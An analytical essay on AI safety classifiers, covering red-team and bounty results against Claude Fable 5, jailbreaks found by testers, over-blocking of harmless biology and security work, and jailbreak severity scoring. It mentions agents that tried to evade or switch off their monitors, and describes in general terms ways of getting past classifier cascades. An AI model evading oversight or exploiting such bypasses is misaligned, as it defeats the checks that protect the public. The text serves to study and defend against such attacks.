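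A topic is easier to recognise than an intention. A user who claims to be a vaccine researcher may mislead a classifier that judges his purpose, but a classifier that judges the topic can still recognise that he is talking about biology. The disadvantage is that the second model must also examine harmless conversations, such as students' questions about their biology homework. If 4% of conversations concerned biology, it would examine 4% of the traffic, not far from the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe escalated. The same approach would require a lot of computation for computer security, because so many people use chatbots for programming and harmless code can look much like the start of an attack.

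As in any cascade, an attacker who gets past the first step avoids the stronger model behind it. Here, the attacker gets past the first step by hiding the subject.

AISI's testers attacked ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Davies reports that they found several ways past the safeguards and worked with OpenAI to fix them. He doesn't separate the effect of the monitors from that of the protected models' own refusals, so his account shows that outsiders could break the complete systems, but not how much harder the monitors made it.

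### Claude Fable 5 before its release

The most recent of these tests are those of Claude Fable 5, which are of particular interest because its safeguards were bypassed in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to selected partners, but classifiers guard Fable 5 against misuse in areas such as biology and computer security. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a cascade for computer security with the same design as the newest system in the Cunningham study. Requests that the cascade blocks usually go to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

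Anthropic trained these classifiers mainly on long tasks in which the model works as an agent, since it expects large-scale abuse to take that form. This makes them harder to test than classifiers for weapons questions, because a tester has to check whether the agent completes an entire attack rather than just compare an answer with a list of points.

One test, without any jailbreaks, used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. A model has to work out how an attacker could use each flaw. The classifiers flagged Fable 5 in 407 of 410 runs (99.3%), on average after 27 turns in runs that could last up to 300. On a scale of 16 steps towards a complete attack, the unguarded model averaged more than ten and Opus 4.8 fewer than six, which gives an idea of the capability the classifiers are meant to withhold.

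For the tests with attackers, Anthropic designed a series of realistic tasks that the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so if a tester failed at one, the cause was probably the safeguards rather than a lack of ability in the model. Anthropic gave some of the tasks to outside companies and also ran its own attacks on the system, both by hand and with automated tools.

It also set a standard in advance that the classifiers should withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, though they did not need to be perfect.

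AISI tested the final version and has reported interim findings. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack as an agent. They could not reliably get it to complete long tasks, though they were still working on this when Fable 5 was released. AISI warns against comparing these times with its results for other systems, because it had little time for testing and had to adapt its methods to agents.

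Whether the classifiers met Anthropic's standard depends on what counts as breaking them. They failed on single questions after a few hours, but after more than two days they had not yet failed on complete attacks by an agent, which Anthropic cares about most.

Gray Swan, which runs red-teaming competitions, organised a two-part bounty programme for Anthropic. In one part, invited participants attacked Fable 5 itself. The other part was open to anyone and targeted Opus 4.8 with the same classifier and a similar probe. The public had made about 100,000 attempts by 5 June. Participants could use other AI models for help, as long as the essential reasoning came from the guarded model.

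Anthropic said in a statement quoted by ITPro that over 1,000 hours of testing in an external bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak, and that outside red-teaming organisations had found none either. By the same arithmetic as before, finding none in 1,000 hours is compatible with a rate of one universal jailbreak about every 330 hours.

Quartz (2026) reports a broader claim by Anthropic that the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours attacking the models before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. For AISI, this is true only in the narrow sense Anthropic gives the term, which in this area means a jailbreak that unlocks most or all computer security tasks. AISI's attack did not reliably work on long tasks, but it did work on single questions in several areas, and a reader of Anthropic's claim would hardly guess that government testers had got that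 far in a few hours.

What the classifiers should block is also less clear than with chemical weapons. In a later post, Anthropic explains that the classifiers should block requests to write ransomware or to break into a company's network, even with the company's permission, because the model can't verify that permission. They should allow users to search for software flaws that other widely available models can find, but not for flaws that only top experts would notice. A tester who gets Fable 5 to find a flaw therefore has to know what competing models can do to judge whether the classifiers failed, and the correct answer may change when a competitor releases a better model.

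Public claims of successful jailbreaks are also hard to assess. Shortly after the launch, a researcher published what he presented as the results of a jailbreak. According to Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. An independent expert would need the full exchanges and Anthropic's records to settle such disputes. Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5's security classifiers, but Anthropic reviews the submissions itself.

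### Tests inside the companies

In November 2026, Business Standard reported that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews, and Google DeepMind combines them with specialist red teams. Google's researchers had already found that attackers can get past the company's probes by adapting to them.

OpenAI has also begun testing monitors that watch its own AI agents for misbehaviour. The tests, which it described in October 2026, use recorded and simulated incidents in which agents tried to evade or switch off the monitoring. The attacker is the monitored agent itself, so the tests provide little evidence of how well a guard model copes with a malicious user.

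A paper that Anthropic published on 13 November criticises some common testing methods, including tests with single prompts. Single-prompt tests miss cases where a model refuses a request at first but gives in after several follow-up questions. Anthropic instead has one AI model play the user and react to the answers, and the tested model fails if any of its answers is inappropriate. This is a sensible standard for guard models too, because blocking a later answer doesn't help if the user already has a harmful one.

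The paper also warns that AI models used as judges may overlook harmful information and tend to favour long answers. Participants in Anthropic's first bounty programme had exploited the same bias almost two years earlier.

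## False alarms and where to set the threshold

Because harmful exchanges are rare, even a very accurate guard model is usually wrong when it blocks something.

### Why most blocked exchanges are harmless

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges and 10 of them are harmful. The figure of 10 is an assumption, not a measurement. If the guard model blocks 0.05% of the traffic, the rate of Anthropic's probe-based system, it blocks 500 exchanges. Even if it catches all 10 harmful ones, at least 490 of the 500 are false alarms:

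*share of blocks that are correct ≤ harmful exchanges / blocked exchanges = 10 / 500 = 2%*

This guard model catches every harmful exchange and wrongly flags only about one harmless exchange in 2,000, whereas the most accurate open-weight model in Young's test wrongly flagged 9% of harmless prompts. Even with this guard model, if 100 of the million exchanges were harmful, at least 400 of the 500 blocks would be false alarms. For half of the blocks to be correct, at least 250 exchanges would have to be harmful.

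A single block is therefore poor evidence that a user means harm, and an operator who banned people after one block would ban mostly harmless users. Waiting for several blocks helps, although a biologist asking harmless questions may also be blocked several times.

The average also doesn't show who gets blocked. If all 500 blocks fell on the 1% of exchanges that concern biology or chemistry, the system would refuse 5% of those exchanges and none of the others.

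### From 0.38% to 0.05%

Published refusal rates have fallen a long way since Sharma and colleagues' prototype, which refused about 44% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare their own systems with a much lower figure from the same 2025 study, 0.38%:

| System | Traffic refused | Refusals per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| System in the 2025 study | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| Separate input and output classifiers, rebuilt | 0.073% | 730 |
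| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380 |
| Cascade of two language models | 0.036% | 360 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 0.050% | 500 |

The refusal rate fell nearly eightfold, from 0.38% to 0.050%, but about 93% of that fall happened before the design changed. The rebuilt system in the second row still has the old design, with separate input and output classifiers, and it refused only 0.073%. The last system refuses slightly more than the two before it, with 140 more refusals per million exchanges than the cascade of two language models.

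Even the four newer rates are not strictly comparable. The systems guarded three different versions of Claude, whose users may ask different things. Cunningham and colleagues say the rates come from the first week of live use, but the 0.05% rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score real traffic without blocking it. In live use, people who are refused may rephrase their question and be refused again, so the rate might be higher.

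The probe may be one reason the last system refuses more. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The second classifier can correct such mistakes, but the probe's logit still has a weight of 55% in the final score.

Some academic tests allow far more false alarms. At the 15% rate that McKenzie and colleagues allowed, a service would block 150,000 of every million harmless exchanges, 300 times as many as Anthropic's last system would. The gap could be smaller in practice, because a test set may contain more borderline questions than ordinary traffic does, but it would have to be much smaller for a popular chatbot to use such a threshold.

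### What each mistake costs

In principle, an operator can work out the right threshold from the harm that each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that an exchange is harmful, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Blocking does less harm than allowing if

*p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)*

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.001, and the operator should block a request even when 998 out of 1,000 requests like it are harmless. A system whose blocks are 98% false alarms may therefore have a sensible threshold if it guards against weapons that could kill thousands, though that share would be far too high for a swear-word filter.

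The numbers needed to set a threshold are hard to estimate. Guard models' scores are often poor estimates of probability, and nobody can reliably quantify the harm from a miss that might contribute to an epidemic. The harm from a false alarm also varies, since blocking an engineer who is repairing a hospital's software does more damage than blocking a question about homework.

### When the same words can be harmless or harmful

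Complete instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous no matter who reads them, and very few people have a legitimate reason to ask a chatbot for them. A classifier can learn to recognise these instructions from the text alone.

Requests in dual-use fields are harder to classify. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with breaking into a company's network, and the company has hired 990 of them to test its defences. If they all use the same words, a classifier that reads only those words has to give them all the same score. It can either flag every request, producing 990 false alarms, or allow every request, producing 10 misses. More training can't improve this, because the text doesn't show who the people are or whether they have permission.

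In biology, too, legitimate research can resemble dangerous work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists have to grow a dangerous pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers exploit this ambiguity by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

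### Four categories of computer security

When Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after a suspension, Anthropic published a list of what its security classifiers should and should not block. The list has four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, turning software flaws into working attacks, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
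| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure programming, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though some false alarms will occur |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, such as evading detection. It prohibits them because attackers gain much more from them than defenders do. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, do high-risk dual-use work every day.

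These categories make any measurement of false alarms harder. Anthropic intends the classifiers to stop even a penetration tester who has a signed contract, so a test based on its policy would count that block as correct, while the tester would call it a false alarm. A developer can therefore reduce its official false-alarm rate just by broadening the range of content it intends to block.

In practice, the boundaries are also less clear than the list implies. In July, Anthropic listed taking malware apart to study it among the benign uses. By October, it warned on its help page that safety classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on its generally available models.

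### The safety margin

Anthropic blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests as part of what it calls the safety margin. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than for any earlier model and expected this to frustrate users.

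The main argument for a wide margin is that it makes small bypasses harmless. Suppose that all dangerous requests have a logit of at least 3, and that a jailbreak lowers the logit of any request by 4. If the classifier blocks everything above 0, a dangerous request can drop from 3 to −1 and get through. If the classifier blocks everything above −3, the same request stays blocked. The jailbreak then works only on requests whose original logit was between −3 and 1, none of which are dangerous.

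The wider margin works only against jailbreaks that lower the score a little. A jailbreak that lowered it by 7 would still get a dangerous request through, and strong attacks can have large effects, as they did on Llama Guard 3. The argument also assumes that requests with similar scores are about equally harmful, which may not be true if the classifier makes mistakes.

On 30 June, Anthropic said that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor and of the kind the margin is meant to absorb. That is hard to reconcile with the jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute found before the release, which got the model to answer single questions about exploiting software flaws. Such questions belong to the high-risk category rather than the margin.

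Anthropic also argues that starting with a very broad biology classifier let it release Fable 5 while it was still refining the safeguards, weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a more precise classifier. Most users have no interest in virology, so they gained from the early release and lost almost nothing.

### How often a weaker model takes over

At launch, the fallback from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 applied to computer security, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model). Users got a notice each time. Anthropic said its early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions.

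That figure is not comparable with a refusal rate per exchange, because one flagged request puts a whole session in the other 5%. If every session had 20 requests and fallbacks occurred at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests (1 − 0.95^(1/20)). But fallbacks probably cluster in the sessions of people who work in the affected fields.

Switching to Opus 4.8 hardly matters for a simple question, but it can matter for harder work, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows with results from Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks the safeguards sent to it, though these may have been harder or easier than the rest. The combined pass rate of 22.0% implies that roughly 15% of the tasks went to the weaker model.

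The effect is much larger if a refusal counts as a failure. Fable 5's accuracy on the science questions of GPQA Diamond then falls from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. The safeguards therefore intervened on at least 37% of the questions.

With a fallback, the user at least knows what has happened. Fable 5 also had a safeguard aimed at people developing advanced language models, but it was not visible at first. After protests from open-source researchers and AI safety experts, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. A hidden intervention is worse than an open refusal because the user doesn't know to report a mistake or try another model.

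### False alarms by subject

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports a small test from June 2026 with harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions. Each subject had 15 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 of them, while the safeguards around Fable 5 blocked 43:

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| School biology | 15 of 15 |
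| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| School mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects, half of which came from the life sciences and chemistry, so it is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary traffic.

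The test's main finding is that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, but 15 questions per subject are too few to be sure the difference is real. If the classifier blocked both subjects at the same underlying rate, all four unblocked questions would be in virology by chance about 5% of the time. The classifier blocked none of the 15 computer security questions, but its true block rate for that subject could still be as high as about 20%. Those questions were also about concepts, and a classifier that allows them may still block practical work on code.

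Anthropic later said that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The biology results that the study treats as a misfire were therefore apparently what Anthropic had trained the classifier to produce.

In August, Anthropic replaced the classifier. The company rewrote its constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted outside experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, these changes reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users can now ask about laboratory results and symptoms with far fewer interruptions, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figures for how well it withstands attack.

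The improvement shows that much of the launch margin was a temporary substitute for a better classifier. It doesn't show that a similar improvement is possible in computer security, where the line between permitted and forbidden work often depends on the user. The security classifier that Anthropic added after the June suspension flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the previous one did. Claude Opus 5 is less restrictive, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that its flagged security requests fall back to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5's do.

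Neither the MMLU test nor Cunningham and colleagues' study gives false-alarm rates by language or user group. A nurse, or someone who writes in Hindi, might get many more false alarms than average, and these results would not show it.

### The defenders' complaint

Security professionals have the strongest complaint, because almost all their work looks suspicious to a classifier. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have met high refusal rates across the leading AI models. These refusals waste defenders' time, and a flaw they can't get help finding may stay open until an attacker finds it with another tool.

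This raises *F*, the harm done by a false alarm, in the formula above, and so raises the threshold. Anthropic accepts part of the argument, so it does not try to block all searches for software flaws. It reasons that defenders gain more than attackers from reports of these flaws, because defenders learn what to repair. It judges that help with writing working attacks benefits attackers more than defenders.

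I find Anthropic's case convincing for biological weapons, where a single miss could be catastrophic and most blocked users lose little. It is weaker for computer security, because the users blocked by the margin are often the people who protect everyone else.

### Access for verified users

Developers can reduce this conflict by finding out who is asking. Suppose one in 100 people who send a certain request is a criminal, but only one in 100,000 verified users who send it is. If the threshold for blocking is a 0.001 probability that the sender is a criminal, the operator should block the request by default but allow it for verified users.

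Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, which cover Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests, developing working attacks | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
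| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals must show a government-issued identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that they use certain security measures, such as replacing access keys at least every seven days. For Red Team access, they also need background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of their expertise. A small testing firm without an established accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized access together with the US government.

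Members generally must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and they need separate approval to use the models in work for customers. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and some other activities at every level. It also warns that the classifiers may still block permitted work.

Some legitimate defenders will not get access. In October, Anthropic listed reasons for refusing an organisation, including its legal environment and the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police.

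OpenAI began a similar programme in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). It now has two levels, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks. Individuals can join only Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, prove their identity and own a physical security key. They must also give up password sign-in and email recovery, so anyone who loses all their keys may lose the account permanently. These demands are reasonable because attackers have more incentive to steal an account with fewer safeguards.

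Blue reduces refusals on some models, but several others, including Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. Approved users also have to turn on the reduced safeguards, and some blocks remain even then. OpenAI says Daybreak isn't available in every region. It also removed access from some individual Blue users because of a technical error in its verification process, and they had to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

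Both companies have also started programmes for the life sciences. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is open to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company and meet its biosafety and security standards. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biological work.

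## What developers do after a guard model has been bypassed

Strict thresholds and identity checks make successful jailbreaks rarer, but no developer has eliminated jailbreaks entirely. When someone reports one, the developer has to judge how dangerous it is, repair the guard model and find out whether anyone has already used the jailbreak. In June 2026, Anthropic had to do this for Claude Fable 5 while a government order kept the model out of use.

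### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its security classifiers, and Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think-tank analysis, says that researchers at several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model too.

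On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government export control order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never used export controls to restrict an AI model before.

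Accounts differ on whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. CNAS writes that the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had described their evidence only orally.

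On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

### How serious the bypass was

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find several flaws in program code and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. From this, Anthropic concluded that the bypass was minor and only affected the safety margin, where the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless.

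This comparison shows that the flaws were easy to find, but not that the technique would have failed on harder ones. To check, a tester would have to use the technique on code with flaws that only Fable 5 can find and see whether the classifiers intervened. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos models, but describes no such test. The officials therefore had some reason to worry, even if the demonstration was harmless.

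Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), she concluded that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would make the model less useful to defenders, who need this kind of help to repair their software.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, working with the government, and says that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Moussouris was right about the drawback, which is that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. The 99% applies only to that specific technique, so a variant might get through more often.

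Requests that the classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. The repair therefore matters mainly if the technique would also have worked on flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find, and Anthropic's comparison doesn't show whether it would have.

Much of this account depends on Anthropic's word:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Weaker models could find the same flaws | Anthropic's tests; outside security experts say that other models can do similar work |
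| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic alone |
| The new classifier causes more false alarms | Anthropic alone, though it has no obvious reason to invent this |
| The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found the old and new safeguards extremely strong | Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view |
| Fable 5's safeguards held in a test published on 29 July | FAR.AI, which ran the test |

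The last row is the best outside evidence about the repaired system. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but that an attacker could reliably jailbreak either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. The test covered help with chemical, biological and computer attacks, so its scope was much broader than the technique Amazon had reported.

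### Can a developer rule out bypasses?

The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* suggests that US officials may want models to be "unhackable" before companies offer them abroad. This is the outlet's own interpretation, and the article quotes no official demanding it, though one complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could occur. Officials also objected on procedural grounds that the company had released Fable 5 before the government had set up a planned clearinghouse for such models.

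Anthropic replied that probably no company can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that it had said so at launch. It argued that if governments recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, leading developers could release almost nothing. A source at Anthropic says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company's executives also told officials the bypass did not reveal a flaw in the safety systems. That claim is hard to accept without qualification, because Anthropic then trained a new classifier to stop the bypass.

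CNAS agrees with Anthropic on the technical point that better training data makes holes in a classifier harder to find but doesn't remove them. A classifier learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden text from examples, and no set of examples can teach it to classify every possible text correctly.

GPT-5.5 shows what a strict rule would mean in practice. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for it within six hours in April 2026. By Anthropic's description, a universal jailbreak is a more serious kind of failure than the one Amazon reported. Yet the US government did not impose export controls on GPT-5.5; Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the first models it restricted in this way.

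About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. SC Media reports that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led the group. They mainly argued that Anthropic's models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, so the order took a useful tool from defenders without depriving attackers of much. That argument fits poorly with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 does such work more effectively than any other model. It makes more sense for Fable 5, whose classifiers are supposed to withhold those abilities.

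A government can reasonably demand a quick and reliable judgement of how bad a jailbreak is, though not that a model have none. CNAS proposes a permanent process in which US agencies reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variants of it, test it on other companies' models and choose a response to match the risk, from a small repair to cutting off public access. In June, by contrast, Anthropic published its comparison with other models only after the government had ordered the restriction.

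### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for making such judgements, which it had begun to develop with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only computer security and scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
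| Breadth | The same technique works for more kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker who knows the technique needs less effort and skill to use it |
| Discoverability | An attacker can find or obtain the technique more easily |

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level, from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. If each were three times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one.

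The scale has two further rules. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 whatever the other scores are. Otherwise, the provisional level is a floor:

*final level ≥ level computed from (gain + breadth + ease + discoverability)*

Reviewers can raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. This prevents a developer from computing an embarrassing score and then explaining it away, though the developer can still give low scores on the individual axes, which also require judgement.

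Reviewers need to be able to raise a jailbreak's provisional level because adding up the scores can hide an extreme one. One jailbreak might score 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else, while another scores 1 on each axis. Both total 4 and get the same provisional level, although the first gives an attacker expert-level help and the second barely helps.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021 in a component used by a huge number of programs. Imagine that somebody jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw:

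| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Finds Log4Shell | Finds Log4Shell |
| Other tools that can find it | None, by assumption | Every scanner |
| Capability gain | Above zero | Zero |
| Severity | Above CJS-0 | CJS-0 |

The model behaves the same way in both cases. In 2021, its output would have given an attacker a way into many undefended systems, whereas today an attacker could get the same information from a free tool.

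The example also shows why the floor alone isn't enough. A technique that finds only one flaw scores zero for breadth, even if that flaw is as serious as Log4Shell was in 2021. Anthropic therefore lists a new, critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level. Other reasons are that nobody can repair the weakness soon, or that an attacker could combine it with another unrepaired weakness.

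If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon bypass provided no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores, even though the technique was simple and the press had described it within days. But if the same technique also worked on flaws that only Fable 5 can find, its capability gain would be higher. The rating therefore depends on whether reviewers score only the demonstration they have or everything the technique might do.

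If a jailbreak's severity is measured by what attackers gain over other available tools, it can fall because another company was careless. When a competitor releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, a jailbreak of the well-guarded model gives attackers nothing new, and its severity falls to zero. This result is awkward, but it is correct as a measure of added risk.

CNAS suggested a different set of axes shortly before Anthropic's draft appeared. Three of them roughly match capability gain, breadth and discoverability. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Depth would capture what the UK AI Security Institute found when it tested Fable 5 before release. Its testers had a jailbreak for single answers within hours but took days to extend it to agentic tasks.

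The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kumari, *Explained*), released the first version of its own framework for jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws, and says it grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, among other things. A good early test would be for several companies to score the same jailbreak independently. If their scores differed widely, governments would gain little from the common vocabulary.

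### Retraining on a few examples

Once a developer knows about a jailbreak, the quickest lasting fix is usually to retrain the guard model. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., November 2024) describes a way to do this. A language model writes many variants of one example of the new jailbreak, and the developer fine-tunes an input classifier on them.

Given one example of each type of jailbreak, this method reduced attack success rates by a factor of more than 240 on jailbreaks of the same types and more than 15 on less similar ones. An attack that had worked 48% of the time would then work less than 0.2% of the time if it was of the same type, or less than 3.2% if it was less similar. Later studies of hardened guard models also found large gains against known families of attack, but provided little evidence about new ones.

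The new Fable 5 classifier, a recent example from a live service, was ready 18 days after the export order. But Anthropic had to satisfy the government as well as train the classifier, so the 18 days are weak evidence of how fast retraining can be.

Each repair can also add false alarms. Suppose a system refuses 0.05% of traffic and each repair adds 0.01 percentage points. After 20 repairs it refuses 0.25%, five times the original rate. To avoid this, the developer has to retrain on harmless requests that resemble the new attack. The developer also has to test each new version on old attacks to make sure it still catches them.

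Fast retraining is also of limited use if the developer learns of the jailbreak late:

*days of exposure = days until the developer finds out + days until the repair is live*

If a jailbreak goes unnoticed for 40 days and then takes five days to repair, attackers can use it for 45 days. Cutting the repair time to one day shortens that period by four days, while halving the time to discovery shortens it by 20. Developers therefore need ways to learn about jailbreaks early, and an older safeguards report by Anthropic lists a bounty programme and offline monitoring alongside rapid response.

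### Paying people to report jailbreaks

A bounty programme tests a system and supplies the examples needed to repair it. When Anthropic opened its HackerOne programme for Fable 5, it said it was forming a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using against power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity.

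Bounty programmes clearly find weaknesses. Anthropic's campaigns found some in its classifiers and others in the software around them. It is much harder to show that bounty programmes find weaknesses before criminals do, because criminals don't report the ones they find.

One way to estimate how many jailbreaks remain is to compare two independent groups of testers. If the first group finds *a* jailbreaks, the second finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, then

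*estimated total = a × b / c*

Suppose bounty participants find 10 jailbreaks, outside experts find 8, and 2 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 40, of which the developer knows 16. The method assumes that all jailbreaks are equally easy to find, but some are harder, so the true number is probably higher. One reason for caution is that when outside experts tested Anthropic's cascade of two language models, they found universal jailbreaks that the bounty participants had missed.

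AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that developers need better channels for outside researchers. It cites research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Paying for so many jailbreaks one at a time would be a slow way to repair a system, and the developer would do better to rebuild its safeguards first. Bounties make more sense when a new jailbreak already takes an expert days to find.

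The Amazon case also shows that a reporting channel isn't enough. Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass, but the two companies and the government had no agreed way to rate it, and within days the bypass had become a matter for the White House.

### Looking for patterns across requests

A guard model usually checks one exchange at a time, so it can't detect that an account has sent 50 slightly different versions of the same forbidden question. Developers can look for such patterns in stored records. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days for this purpose, and admits that the rule has hurt its relationship with customers.

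Repairing a guard model only stops future use of a jailbreak, but a developer that has stored records of traffic can also investigate past use. It can run the retrained classifier over the past month's traffic to find out who used the jailbreak before anyone reported it and what the model gave them, then decide whether to ban them.

The simplest form of monitoring counts how often the system blocks each account. Suppose harmless exchanges have a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, and the operator reviews any account with at least five blocks in 1,000 exchanges. An ordinary user gets 0.5 blocks on average. If false alarms are independent, the chance of five or more is

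*1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2 + 0.5³/6 + 0.5⁴/24) ≈ 0.017%*

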